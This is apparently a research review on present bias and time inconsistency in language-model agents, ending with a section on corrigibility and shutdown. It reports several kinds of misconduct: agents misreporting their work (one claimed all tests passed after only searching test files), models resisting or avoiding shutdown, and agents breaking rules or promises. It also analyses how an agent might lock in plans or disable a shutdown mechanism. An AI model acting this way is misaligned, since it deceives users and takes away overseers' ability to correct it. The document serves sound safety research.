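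Zheng and colleagues used a simple rule for when an agent should stop. It should continue if the chance that the next step brings an improvement, multiplied by the expected size of that improvement, is greater than the cost of the step. For example, a 10% chance of gaining 14 points makes one more step worth 1.4 points. Improvements were less likely after long stretches without progress, but runs with more room to improve gained more when they did improve.

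The agents' decisions to stop didn't follow this rule. They tended to stop just after submitting work, whether or not it had improved their score. Other runs of the same model on the same task, which had similar scores at that moment but continued, gained another 4.8 points on average by the deadline. Extra time could not lower the score, because only the best submission counted.

Present bias might produce this pattern if submitting lets an agent finish immediately and the agent gives extra weight to finishing now. But an agent that wrongly thinks its work is good enough would also submit it and stop. Nobody asked the agents at the start how long they intended to work or what score would satisfy them, so the runs can't show whether they changed their minds.

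Giving up is sometimes the right choice. *BAGEN* (2026) tested a rule that ended a run as soon as the model predicted that it couldn't succeed. This saved 28% to 64% of the tokens spent on failing runs, depending on the model, and lowered the overall success rate by 1.6 to 4.2 percentage points. An agent that stops for this reason is responding to new information.

Agents may also take shortcuts because they don't know how to do the task properly. *BABA-Bench* (Vasudevan, Mehta and Sweeney, 2026) tested 14 models on arranging medical care for simulated patients, with up to 150 actions per case. In 28% of the runs that achieved every required outcome, the agent broke a rule, for example by acting without the patient's permission. Supplying a valid route raised the share of runs that achieved every outcome without breaking a rule from 29.8% to 91.5% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and from 44.0% to 97.2%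 for Muse Spark 1.2. These agents seem to have had trouble finding a valid route, but supplying one also reduces the work, so it would help an impatient agent too.

### Random and systematic errors

If an agent breaks its plan in some runs but not others, the cause may be chance. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) divided models' errors into a systematic part, which stays the same across attempts, and a random part, which varies. They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, usually with at least 30 attempts at each question or coding task. The random share of the error was larger on tasks that took more reasoning or actions.

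Harder tasks usually take longer, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same task. Attempts with more actions than the median had a larger random share, even though longer and shorter attempts had similar average scores. This doesn't show that an agent becomes more erratic as it works, because the researchers scored only the finished code and an attempt may be long because something went wrong early.

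A large random share also doesn't rule out present bias. Suppose an agent plans to test its code but skips the tests in 30% of runs, and we score each run 1 if the agent tests and 0 if it doesn't.

- The total error is the average squared distance from 1, which is 0.30.
- The systematic part is the squared distance between the average score of 0.70 and 1, which is 0.09.
- The random part is the variance of the scores, 0.70 × 0.30, which is 0.21.

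By this measure, 70% of the error is random, even though every departure from the plan is in the same direction. An agent whose present bias sometimes outweighed its other reasons would produce this result. Hägele and colleagues scored coding tasks similarly, giving each automated test of the code a 1 or 0. A researcher looking for present bias therefore still has to check the direction of the departures.

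### Which departures could be discounting

It can be hard to tell from a log why an agent broke its plan, but an experimenter should be able to distinguish the causes by changing one thing at a time. The table shows how each change should affect departures from the plan if each cause acted alone.

| Cause | Replace the record with filler of the same length | Make the limit seem further away | Delay both rewards equally |
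|---|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Continue | Continue | Stop |
| Copying the record | Stop | Continue | Continue |
| Hurrying near a limit | Continue | Stop | Continue |
| Random error | Continue in both directions | Continue in both directions | Continue in both directions |

Arike and colleagues made the first change and found much less drift, which suggests that the record had changed the agent's goal. Cognition made the second, and the hurrying stopped. None of the experiments on long tasks described here included the third, so none of them can show that present bias caused an agent to break its plan.

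Hirzel and Jabbarvand (2026), in *From Plan to Action*, examined 21,120 runs in which four models tried to fix software problems under various plans. Repeating the plan at intervals reduced violations and improved results. A reminder doesn't change when any reward arrives, so some of these agents had probably lost track of the plan rather than come to prefer an earlier reward.

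## What present bias would do to multi-step work, and how commitments help

Economists and computer scientists have worked out what present bias would do to a long task. Kleinberg and Oren (2014), in *Time-Inconsistent Planning*, represent a task as a graph. Each node is a state of progress, and each arrow between nodes is a step with a cost. At every node, the agent compares all the routes to the finish and picks the one with the lowest value of

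cost of the next step + β × total cost of the later steps.

The agent takes the first step of its planned route, then plans again from the new node. This is the beta-delta model with delta set to 1, and the agent is naive because it expects to follow the rest of its route.

In one of their examples, beta is 0.5, so the agent counts each later step at half its actual effort. Three routes have steps that take 16 + 2 + 2, 8 + 8 + 8 and 8 + 2 + 16 units of effort. The agent starts on the second route because it seems to take the least effort, 16 units. The second and third routes share their first step, and after taking it the agent compares 8 + 8 with 2 + 16. These look like 12 and 10, so the agent switches to the third route. It spends 26 units in total, while the first route would have taken 20.

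### A job that gets harder every day

Suppose a job takes 10 units of effort on day 0 and one more unit each day after that, and the agent must do it by day 8. Beta is 0.8, which is within the range of estimates for people's effort. An agent with consistent preferences does the job on day 0.

A naive agent compares 10 today with 0.8 × 11 = 8.8 for tomorrow, and decides to do the job tomorrow. The next day it compares 11 with 9.6 and postpones again. It keeps postponing until day 8, when the figure has risen to 18 and the agent has to do the job.

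A sophisticated agent knows that it will be tempted again, so it works backwards from the deadline. On day 7 it would wait, because acting costs 17 and waiting until day 8 feels like 0.8 × 18 = 14.4. It would also wait on days 6 and 5. On day 4 it would act, because acting costs 14 and it knows that if it waits, it will keep waiting until day 8, which feels like 14.4. The table shows the same reasoning back to day 0.

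| Day | Cost of acting | Waiting, as the naive agent sees it | Waiting, as the sophisticated agent sees it | Sophisticated choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 18 | – | – | Act |
| 7 | 17 | 14.4 | 14.4 | Wait |
| 6 | 16 | 13.6 | 14.4 | Wait |
| 5 | 15 | 12.8 | 14.4 | Wait |
| 4 | 14 | 12.0 | 14.4 | Act |
| 3 | 13 | 11.2 | 11.2 | Wait |
| 2 | 12 | 10.4 | 11.2 | Wait |
| 1 | 11 | 9.6 | 11.2 | Act |
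| 0 | 10 | 8.8 | 8.8 | Wait |

The sophisticated agent therefore does the job on day 1 at a cost of 11. It still puts the job off once because it has the same bias as the naive agent. The only difference is that it predicts the bias.

An agent that slightly underestimates its future bias can do as badly as one that doesn't foresee it at all. An agent with a beta of 0.8 that believes its beta will be 0.9 from tomorrow always expects to do the job within a day or two, so it keeps waiting and also pays 18. An agent that overestimates its bias, expecting a beta of 0.7, acts on day 2 and pays 12.

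### How large the waste can get

The naive agent's cost in this example stays below twice the minimum only because the cost grows slowly. If it rose by 20% a day, waiting would always seem to cost 4% less than acting (0.8 × 1.2 = 0.96), and after 20 days the agent would face 38 times the original cost. Kleinberg and Oren used a similar example to show that the ratio of a naive agent's cost to the lowest possible cost can grow exponentially with the number of nodes in the graph.

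Their main result about this waste is that any graph where the ratio grows this fast must contain a large structure like the one above, with a long chain of states where the agent could finish at each one but doesn't. They took this structure from the economist George Akerlof's description of putting off mailing a package day after day. *Computational issues in time-inconsistent planning* (2014) confirmed their conjecture that this structure is the worst case.

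Agents that foresee their own bias avoid most of this danger. In *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias*, Kleinberg, Oren and Raghavan (2016) proved that these "sophisticated" agents never spend more than 1/β times the minimum effort, however long the task is. If β is 0.8, the limit is 1.25 times the minimum. For agents that underestimate their bias, the effort can grow exponentially too.

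The advantage reverses when the agent is collecting rewards instead of spending effort. A naive agent then always gets at least β times the best possible total, while a sophisticated one can end up with a tiny fraction of it. The sophisticated agent has less reason to hold out today if it expects to give in to a small reward tomorrow.

### What this would mean for agents' work

An agent can keep putting off tests, checks and documentation, as Akerlof kept putting off mailing his package. A coding agent can test a function as soon as it has written it, or write the next function first and test later. The longer it waits, the more code depends on the untested part and the harder a bug is to fix. A naive present-biased agent would keep planning to test after the next step, and would run its tests at the end or not at all.

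This prediction applies only if the agent treats its own effort as undesirable and gives extra weight to the effort of the current step. None of the studies described so far has measured beta for an agent's own work.

A present-biased agent would keep saying that it was about to test and keep putting it off, so skipped tests alone are not evidence of present bias. In the experiment by Hirzel and Jabbarvand, GPT-5 mini often skipped writing a test to reproduce the bug when the problem was easy, and followed the plan more closely when it was hard, which looks more like a judgement about whether the test was needed. When the researchers removed the plan, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 mostly went straight from reading the code to changing it, so they probably skip tests out of habit.

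### Deadlines, rewards and smaller steps

A deadline is the simplest remedy, but the right deadline depends on the agent. Moving the deadline in the example from day 8 to day 2 reduces the naive agent's cost from 18 to 12 but raises the sophisticated agent's cost from 11 to 12. Under the original deadline, the sophisticated agent acts on day 1 because it knows that it would otherwise wait until day 4. Under the new deadline, waiting on day 1 delays the task by only one day, so the agent waits. A deadline of day 3 would make it act on day 0.

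Deadlines can also stop an agent from giving up. Kleinberg and Oren describe a student with a beta of 0.5 who has three weeks to complete two projects. A week takes 1 unit of effort with no project, 4 with one and 9 with both, and finishing the course is worth 16 units. After an idle first week, doing one project in each remaining week seems to take 4 + 2 = 6 units, while leaving both to the last week seems to take 1 + 4.5 = 5.5. The student leaves both, then drops out in the last week because the 9 units of effort exceed the discounted reward of 8. If the teacher requires one project by the end of week two, the student finishes.

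An immediate reward for acting also works if the agent loses it by delaying. In the example with the growing cost, a bonus of just over 1.2, available only on day 0, is enough to make the naive agent act that day. If the agent can collect the bonus whenever it does the job, the bonus has to exceed 6, because postponing the work no longer means losing it. Either kind of bonus works only if the agent values it, and points promised in a prompt may not affect what a language model does.

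Splitting a task into smaller steps helps when the designer doesn't know the agent's beta. Kleinberg and Oren considered a population with betas spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a task that requires effort equal to half the value of its reward. Half of the agents complete it as a single step. With the best division into two steps, 71% do, and with four steps, 84%. The first of the two steps should be smaller (about 41% of the work), because the agent still has the second step ahead of it when it decides whether to start.

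### Changing which steps are possible

The teacher's deadline works by removing an option, but removing options can backfire. Kleinberg and Oren give an example of a naive agent that reaches its goal only if the graph includes a route it will never complete. The agent starts because that route looks attractive, finds that the next step takes too much effort, and finishes by another route. It would not have started if that second route had been the only one. A sophisticated agent can't be misled like this. If it reaches the goal, it would still reach it if the route it takes were the only one.

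Belova, Dementiev and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Approach to Guiding a Present-Biased Agent*, studied a designer who can both remove steps and add them. Their example is an engineer with a beta of 0.5 whose manager wants a thorough evaluation before a product launch. The engineer's routes are:

- A prompt-only shortcut with steps of 10, 2 and 10, which seems to cost 16.
- A simplified route with steps of 10, 8 and 8, which seems to cost 18.
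- The route with the evaluation, with steps of 10, 10 and 10, which seems to cost 20.

The launch is worth 36, or 18 after discounting, so the engineer won't start on anything that seems to cost more than 18. If the manager only blocks the shortcut, the engineer takes the simplified route and still skips the evaluation. The manager therefore also adds a step costing 1 that leads from the simplified route to the one with the evaluation. The engineer still sets out on the simplified route, but after the first step, continuing seems to cost 8 + 4 = 12 and switching seems to cost 1 + 10 = 11, so the engineer switches and does the evaluation. Adding this step without blocking the shortcut would not have worked.

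This method relies on the agent's bias, so the designer needs to know beta and the costs as the agent perceives them. Even with that information, the smallest set of changes is hard to find. Belova and colleagues proved that the problem is NP-hard even for graphs that are nearly trees, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly. Limiting the number of nodes probably doesn't make it easy either, since many alternative steps can connect the same two nodes. The same researchers found an algorithm that is fast when the graph is close to a tree and its routes have few different total costs. That may describe many simple workflows, where most steps follow one another in a fixed order.

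### Binding oneself in advance

Strotz described two strategies for people who foresee their own reversals. They can bind themselves to today's plan, or they can choose the best plan that they will carry out. The sophisticated agent in the example uses the second strategy, but it would also give something up to use the first. If it could commit on the day before day 0 to acting on day 0, it would save 1 the following day or later, which is worth 0.8 to it when it commits.

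O'Donoghue and Rabin's distinction between naive and sophisticated agents implies that the naive agent would pay nothing for the lock, although the lock would save it 8, because it already expects to act on day 0. The sophisticated agent would have to commit before day 0, because once that day arrives it no longer wants to be forced to act that day. Even people who want commitment may not pay for it, as in the Berkeley experiment.

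A developer could try to make an agent sophisticated by warning it about its bias, but making it think about temptation may not help. The marshmallow agents became slightly less patient when they were required to question themselves.

A language model agent usually keeps its plan as text that it can reread. The text may remind the agent what to do, but it doesn't limit or penalise later choices, so it isn't a commitment device. The agent can read "run all tests before submitting" and decide that the instruction no longer applies.

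Earlier text can still influence an agent. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) tested whether models that had upheld a rule in one turn would uphold it under pressure in the next. In one setting, a DeepSeek model resisted a manager's order 25% of the time if it had faced no earlier pressure, and 95% if it had already resisted a manager. Selection may explain part of this difference, since the runs that resisted the first time were probably the more resistant ones. Earlier text can also entrench a mistake. A neutral question led a Kimi model to correct a violation 62% of the time, but only 20% if pressure over costs had caused the violation.

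A commitment binds an agent only if something outside the agent's control enforces it. For example, the software around a coding agent could refuse a submission until the tests have run, as long as the agent cannot edit that software. The economist Thomas Schelling showed that limiting one's own options can also help in dealing with others. *Conditional Recall* (2025) points out that this works only if the others believe the limit will hold.

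Researchers have mostly studied this second use of commitment. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), agents negotiate contracts, written in forms ranging from plain language to code, that an outside authority can enforce. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) reports that *CoopEval* (2026) compared several ways of sustaining cooperation, and that contracts and mediators worked particularly well among capable models. These devices address conflicts between agents, and none of this work tests whether an agent would use one to restrict its own later choices. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) discusses smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, and warns that users may find ways around such devices. Smart contracts also need reliable digital information about whether the agent has done what it agreed to do.

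### Whether agents keep promises and plans

Models often break promises when they gain from it. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested nine models in six games with three to five players. Each model's prompt included its own public announcement and those of the other players, and the model then chose its real move. The models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios on average, from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. GPT-5 did so in 63.9% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 56.6%. The models took 72.9% of the opportunities to gain by breaking a promise without harming the group, and 38.4% of those to gain at the group's expense.

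These are not preference reversals. The researchers chose the models' announcements for them, and the prompt told the models to maximise their payout. In one three-player game, a player gets back half of each token it contributes. An agent following the instruction would therefore intend from the start to contribute nothing, and would do so whatever it had announced.

Other promises fail because the agent has no way to keep them. Tang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Commitments*, gave models 293 requests, such as to send a reminder the next morning. A chatbot without a scheduling tool can't do this, because it doesn't run again until the user writes. When the models had no tools and no information about this limit, four open models with 8 to 14 billion parameters made an empty promise or falsely claimed to have acted in 45.9% of responses, compared with 4.4% for GPT-6.1 Sol. Stating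 the limit in the prompt cut the open models' failures nearly in half, so many of those failures happened because the models lacked this information. Even with a scheduler available, every model sometimes promised to act later without calling it. An agent that stops running between messages has to make that call for its promise to be a commitment.

Agents also forget. In *PM-Bench*, Liu and Gabriel (2026) ran eight models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, through a simulated week of 80 steps with 81 tasks to remember and do at the right moment. Tasks that depended on checking a source such as email were the hardest, and the models completed at most 17% of them on average under any set-up. For tasks announced on one day and due on another, the best average was 50%. Keeping a written to-do list raised the overall score only from 60.0% to 62.8%, and completion of the tasks carried over between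 days fell from 44.6% to 37.5%, though with only seven such tasks this drop could be noise. The models gained nothing by skipping a task, so forgetting or poor monitoring explains the failures better than a change in preference does.

The best evidence from real work is *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, by Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026). They analysed 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents, mostly Claude Code. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, the agents never carried out 27.7% of the planned steps on average. This estimate is rough and may be too high, because about a fifth of the steps that the researchers' software extracted were not really in the agent's text. The software could also miss abandoned steps, because it sorted actions into only six types and could count a planned test run as done if the agent had run some other command.

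Many of these departures may have been sensible, since an agent learns about the code as it works. Sessions with larger departures from the plan were no more likely to end with the developer changing or removing the agent's code. But when agents departed from their plans, their final reports tended to match the plan more closely than the work they had done. One agent reported that all tests passed, although it had only searched through the test files. A developer who relies on such reports to enforce a deadline may not notice that the agent has missed it.

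### Why the remedies depend on the cause

A remedy for present bias can make other problems worse. Suppose an agent has consistent preferences but overlooks the job on 30% of days, at random. With a deadline of day 8, it almost always does the job within a day or two, at an average cost of about 10.4. Moving the deadline to day 0 would reduce the naive agent's cost by 8, but the forgetful agent would miss the deadline 30% of the time, so it needs a second chance or a reminder. Reminders can also cause errors. In PM-Bench, prompting the agents every 30 simulated minutes to check for new information raised the number of wrongly timed actions from 199 to 489.

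Smaller steps and early bonuses do not help an agent whose goal has changed, because they bring forward the rewards of a goal it no longer pursues. A rule that blocks submission until the tests have run would still apply, but it guarantees only that some tests run, and the agent could write tests that always pass. Binding an agent more tightly to its first goal is also risky, because its overseers may later need to change that goal.

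## What time inconsistency would mean for accepting correction and shutdown

Overseers sometimes need to stop an agent or change its goal mid-task. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an AI system corrigible if it cooperates with such corrections, even though its goals may give it reasons to resist. None of the experiments described so far tested whether time inconsistency makes a language model agent more or less corrigible, so arguments about this rest mainly on theory.

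### When plans stay stable

Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Time Consistent Discounting*, worked out which agents keep their plans in every possible environment. At each step k, their agent gives a weight d(k, t) to the reward at each step t from k onwards, and the weights may change as the agent gets older. The agent is time-consistent exactly when the weights it uses at different steps are proportional, meaning that for every k there is a number α such that d(k, t) = α × d(1, t) for all t from k onwards.

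Suppose that at step 1 an agent gives a weight of 0.6 to rewards at step 5 and 0.3 to rewards at step 6. If the weights are 1 and 0.5 when it reaches step 5, its plans are stable, because a reward at step 5 still counts twice as much as one at step 6. If they are 1 and 0.3, the agent may change its mind. For example, suppose it can have either 2 units of reward at step 5 or 5 units at step 6. At step 1 it plans to wait, because it values the later reward at 1.5 and the earlier one at 1.2. At step 5 it takes the 2 units, because it now values them at 2 and the later reward still at 1.5.

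If the weights depend only on the delay, exponential discounting is the only time-consistent rule, as Strotz found. Other rules can be consistent if the weights depend on the date. For example, an agent is consistent if it cares equally about every step up to step 100 and not at all about later ones, or if it gives step t a weight of t^(−β), with β above 1. *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AImu Implementation* (2017) describes the second rule, called power discounting, as an effective choice for artificial agents because they look further ahead as they age.

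An agent that always looks a fixed number of steps ahead fails the test. In Lattimore and Hutter's example, the agent can collect a reward only once, and the reward grows with each step, from 1/2 at step 1 to 2/3 at step 2 and 3/4 at step 3. The agent considers only the current step and the next one. At step 1 it compares 1/2 now with 2/3 at the next step, and waits. At step 2 it compares 2/3 with 3/4 and waits again. Because the next reward is always larger, the agent plans at every step to collect at the next one, and so it never collects.

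An exponential discounter with a factor of 0.9 per step plans from the start to collect at step 3 and follows that plan. At step 2, waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 3/4 = 0.675, slightly more than the 2/3 available then. At step 3, waiting is worth 0.9 × 4/5 = 0.72, less than the 3/4 available.

Lattimore and Hutter also proved that slight inconsistency does limited harm. If an agent replans at every step, its loss has an upper bound that depends on how much its discount weights change between steps. But the bound adds up these changes, so many small ones could still matter over a long task.

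### Locking in a plan

Even an agent with consistent preferences may have a reason to resist correction. An agent that wants to maximise something will usually get more of it by keeping that goal than by letting its overseers replace the goal. Soares and colleagues cite the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro, who argued in 2008 that almost all intelligent agents would therefore try to preserve their goals.

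An agent that foresees its own reversals has a further reason, even if its overseers never intend to change anything. In an example from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent at step 1 gives the rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 weights of 2, 1 and 2. At step 2, it gives the rewards at steps 2 and 3 weights of 3 and 1.

| Plan | Rewards at steps 1, 2 and 3 | Value at step 1 | Value at step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
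| Stop at once | 4, 0, 0 | 8 | – |
| Continue, then take the quick reward | 1, 3, 0 | 5 | 9 |
| Continue, then wait | 1, 1, 3 | 9 | 6 |

At step 1 the agent prefers to continue and then wait, but at step 2 it prefers the quick reward. A naive agent doesn't foresee this change, so it continues and ends up with 5. A sophisticated agent expects the change and stops at once for 8. If the sophisticated agent could commit to waiting, it would get 9, so it would give up as much as 1 for the ability to commit.

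If the agent locks in the plan and its overseers then discover that waiting will cause damage, the lock that keeps the agent from changing its mind may also keep it from following their new instructions. For example, a coding agent might hand the rest of its work to a program that accepts no further input. A lock that overseers can open would hold the agent to its plan just as well, but an agent that doesn't value correction would choose whichever lock was easier to set up.

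This argument assumes an agent with a lot of foresight. Lattimore and Hutter's sophisticated agent knows exactly how its discount weights will change, but nobody has shown that a language model agent can predict its own reversals. The argument assumes much less self-control, because the agent has to act only once, while it still prefers its plan.

Philosophers also disagree about whether rational agents must preserve their goals. In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that they need not, because an agent that drops a goal no longer has any reason to pursue it, so there is no moment at which dropping it is irrational. This weakens the claim that every rational agent would resist a change of goal, but it doesn't remove the incentive in the table, because at step 1 the agent still has its original preferences and the lock is worth having under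 them.

Thorstad (2026) makes a different objection in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*. An agent may have several goals, and one of them, such as respect for what people want, could outweigh the advantage of keeping its plan. The strength of the first argument therefore depends on what else the agent values.

### Unstable plans and unstable obedience

Time inconsistency could also make an agent safer. An agent that keeps changing its mind will struggle to carry out a harmful plan that takes weeks of work before it brings any benefit. But the agent may also abandon an earlier intention to accept correction.

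Present bias can make an agent more or less likely to resist shutdown, depending on which downsides come first. Suppose a naive agent has a beta of 0.8 and a delta of 1, and disabling its shutdown mechanism would take 5 units of effort and bring a benefit of 6 units later. In advance, the agent discounts the effort to 4 and the benefit to 4.8, so it plans to disable the mechanism. When the time comes, it discounts only the benefit, compares 5 with 4.8, and puts the job off.

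Now suppose that obeying a shutdown request means giving up 5 units of reward from a nearly finished task to avoid 6 units of damage later. The calculation is the same as before. The agent plans to obey, but when the request arrives it decides to finish the task first. If another task follows, it may postpone shutting down again. An external shutdown mechanism that doesn't require the agent to do anything would avoid this problem.

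Time inconsistency is also an unreliable protection against harmful plans. An agent needs no patience to take a harmful action with an immediate reward, and a deadline can make even a procrastinating agent act. Notes, schedulers and reminders that help an agent finish useful work would also help it finish harmful work.

There is some evidence that acceptance of shutdown varies with the model and its instructions, but not that it changes over time. Thorstad reviews an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems, then warned them that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown and went on to answer more problems in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 that the instruction took priority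 over all others reduced its rate to 2%.

Researchers at Google DeepMind found that three leading models no longer resisted shutdown at all when the prompt explained how to shut down, so unclear instructions explain much of the resistance. To test for time inconsistency, an experimenter would have to ask a model at the start whether it would stop on request, then give it the same clear request to stop at different points in the task. If the model refused only when a reward was close, present bias would be a plausible cause.

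### Goals that switch at the press of a button

Some designs for corrigible agents deliberately change the agent's preferences. Soares and colleagues examined one called utility indifference, which Stuart Armstrong had proposed. In their model, the agent acts, its overseers decide whether to press a shutdown button, and the agent acts again. The agent pursues its normal goal unless they press the button, which switches its goal to shutting down.

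Simply switching goals doesn't work. If the agent expects 10 units of value from its normal goal and 4 from shutting down, it has a reason to prevent the press. If shutting down is worth 15, it has a reason to cause the press, perhaps by misbehaving. Utility indifference adds a correction to the value of shutting down:

correction = expected normal value if nobody presses the button − expected shutdown value if somebody does.

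If the agent expects a value of 10 without a button press and 4 with one, adding a correction of 6 to the second makes it expect 10 either way. It then won't give up any value to change the chance of a press.

The same correction also leaves the agent no reason to keep its shutdown button working. Soares and colleagues imagine an agent writing software to control heavy machinery on a building site. In the table, which uses made-up numbers, the agent saves a little effort by writing software that ignores shutdown commands.

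| Software | Value without a press | Shutdown value before correction | Correction | Corrected shutdown value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obeys shutdown commands | 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Ignores shutdown commands | 10.1 | −100 | 110.1 | 10.1 |

The agent chooses the software that ignores the commands because doing so saves 0.1. The correction makes up for any loss from a bad shutdown, so even this small saving decides the choice. Arbital's *Utility indifference* lists making the agent want to preserve the switch as an aim of such designs, and this version fails to achieve it.

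*Human Control* (2023) identifies the same weakness, warning that these agents don't prepare for shutdown and may build other agents that resist it. It also proves that utility indifference can work under certain assumptions, including that the agent can still obey no matter what it did earlier. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows that an agent may still have a reason to avoid reaching the point of shutdown if its compensation depends on what it expects once it gets there.

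The agent's change of goals when the shutdown button is pressed is not strictly time inconsistency, because the press is new information and the agent expected to shut down if it came. But the agent's earlier choices can still frustrate its later goal. If it gives up control of the machinery before the press to save a little effort, it may be unable to stop the machinery afterward, when it wants to.

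Utility indifference can also give an agent a reason to make commitments of its own. Suppose a coin toss will bring 10 units of value on heads and nothing on tails. The agent can build an arm that presses the shutdown button on tails. The button then stays unpressed only on heads, so the expected value given no press rises from 5 to 10. The correction gives the agent the same 10 after a press, so it builds the arm, as if shutting down on tails prevented the bad luck. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

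### Having no preference about when to shut down

The philosopher Elliott Thornley has proposed training agents to have no preference about how long they run. In *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025), a trajectory is one possible run of the agent, from its first action to its shutdown. The agent may prefer one trajectory to another of the same length, but not to one of a different length. Given a direct choice between a short trajectory and a long one, it picks at random, however good or bad either is.

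Thornley proved that, under some further conditions, such an agent never gives anything up just to change its chances of running for longer. One example is an agent that cares only about making paperclips. Each cell below shows the number of paperclips it would make, followed by the probability of shutdown at that point.

| Action | Shutdown after one step | Shutdown after two steps | Expected paperclips |
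|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) | 1.8 |

An agent that maximises expected paperclips resists shutdown, because resisting makes a longer run more likely. Thornley's agent compares resisting with allowing shutdown separately for each possible run length. Allowing shutdown yields one more paperclip at both lengths, so the agent allows it.

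The proposal depends partly on the agent's ability to stick to a plan. A series of offers could lead an agent with no preference between trajectories of different lengths to swap a good long trajectory for a short one, then the short one for a worse long one. Thornley answers that the agent can make a plan and stick to it, but a time-inconsistent agent might fail to do so. However, Thornley expects agents in real use to believe that every trajectory length has some chance of occurring whatever they do, and their preferences over such options would be complete.

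A bigger difficulty is that Thornley's agent can itself be time-inconsistent, even without discounting. Suppose it is about to receive news about a business opportunity:

- After bad news, it will earn $2 in total and run for three steps.
- After good news, it has an 80% chance of shutdown after two steps with $2, and a 20% chance of running for three steps and earning $5.

Before the news, the agent can build a robot that will resist shutdown if the news is good, which raises the 20% chance to 80%. If good and bad news are equally likely, the robot raises average earnings over three-step trajectories from $2.50 to $3.33 and leaves earnings over two-step trajectories at $2. The agent therefore wants the robot, and if a dollar counts equally at both lengths, it would pay up to about 42 cents for it. But if it hasn't built the robot and the good news arrives, it won't pay even a cent to resist.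 The news doesn't explain the change, because the agent already wanted shutdown to be resisted if the news was good.

This makes the first argument apply again, because the agent has a reason to commit itself to something it won't want later, and the commitment blocks shutdown. Thornley accepts that this is a weakness but expects it to matter little in practice, because such commitments take resources.

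Thornley's agent can also look impatient when it isn't. It will steal $2 rather than earn $1 legally, even if stealing cuts its chance of avoiding shutdown and earning another $100 from 99% to 1%. It does so because, however long it runs before shutdown, stealing brings in a dollar more. Yet with the right training, the same agent would give up $1 now for $3 at the next step if the chance of shutdown were the same either way. Thornley replies to the stealing problem that overseers can shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike theft.

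Thorstad mainly objects that the agent would perform worse. Sometimes an agent should run for longer because it has more useful work to do, and an agent that picks lengths at random misses half of these opportunities, however valuable they are. If agents in real use behave as Thornley expects, they won't choose at random, but they still won't give anything up for extra time to finish valuable work. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, objects that the agent treats a tiny chance of surviving a shutdown command as if survival were guaranteed. Developers could give unlikely lengths less weight, but the weights wouldn't adjust when the agent's own actions changed how likely each length was.

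Experiments so far have tested the proposal only in simple settings. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2024) introduced a training method that reduces the reward when an agent keeps choosing the same length, and tried it on simple agents. *Towards shutdownable agents: Generalizing stochastic choice in RL agents and LLMs* (Cullen, Garland and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On 500 test prompts in which delaying shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length, Qwen's average probability of choosing the delay dropped from 62% to 30%, and Llama's from 42% to 23%.

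The improvement is substantial but falls far short of guaranteeing that an agent won't delay shutdown. An agent with a 30% chance of delaying shutdown at each of five independent opportunities would do so at least once 83% of the time. Llama also became reluctant to delay shutdown even when delaying was better at every length, so it had not learned the intended rule exactly. These tests used single prompts, so they can't show whether a model would keep the same attitude throughout a long task.

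### Impatience without inconsistency

An agent can accept shutdown just because it is impatient. In the paperclip example, an exponential discounter with a factor of δ per step values allowing shutdown at 1 + 0.2δ and resisting at 1.8δ. It allows shutdown if δ is below 0.625, and it would make the same choice if asked in advance. Impatience is poor protection if the agent gives up little by resisting. If it gave up only a tenth of a paperclip, δ would have to be below about 0.06 for it to allow shutdown.

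Patience also matters in a theorem by Krakovna and Kramar about an agent in a situation it never met in training. They assume that the agent is equally likely to have learned any goal that fits its training. For every such goal that favours shutting down, another favours staying on, but only if the agent discounts the future lightly enough. Thorstad rejects the assumption that these goals are equally likely, because current models apply what they have learned to new situations. Even if the assumption is right, the theorem gives no reason to expect a very impatient agent to resist shutdown.

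Hudson's design makes the agent as impatient as possible. Its discount factor is zero, so it cares only about its reward for the current action. To keep the agent useful, that reward is a prediction of how much the action will achieve in the long run. Actions that block a change of goal would still get high predictions, so Hudson bases each prediction on what would happen if the agent could refuse changes without giving anything up. The agent then gains nothing by using effort or resources to block them, and a small bonus for accepting changes makes it prefer to accept them.

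Hudson illustrates this with an agent crossing a grid to reach a target. The direct route passes a tile that may trigger a shutdown request, and a button off the route disables such requests. Suppose the direct route is worth 10 if the agent refuses requests, and the detour to the button is worth 9. Under the new goal, the direct route is still worth 10, and accepting requests adds the bonus, so the agent takes the direct route and accepts them. The design worked in grid experiments. A prompt-only version, which Hudson tested on language models, greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to avoid detection and shutdown.

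An agent with a discount factor of zero fails Lattimore and Hutter's test for time consistency, because it gives tomorrow's reward no weight today but positive weight tomorrow. But today it has no preference about what it will do tomorrow, so it never reverses a plan and has nothing to gain from restricting its later choices.
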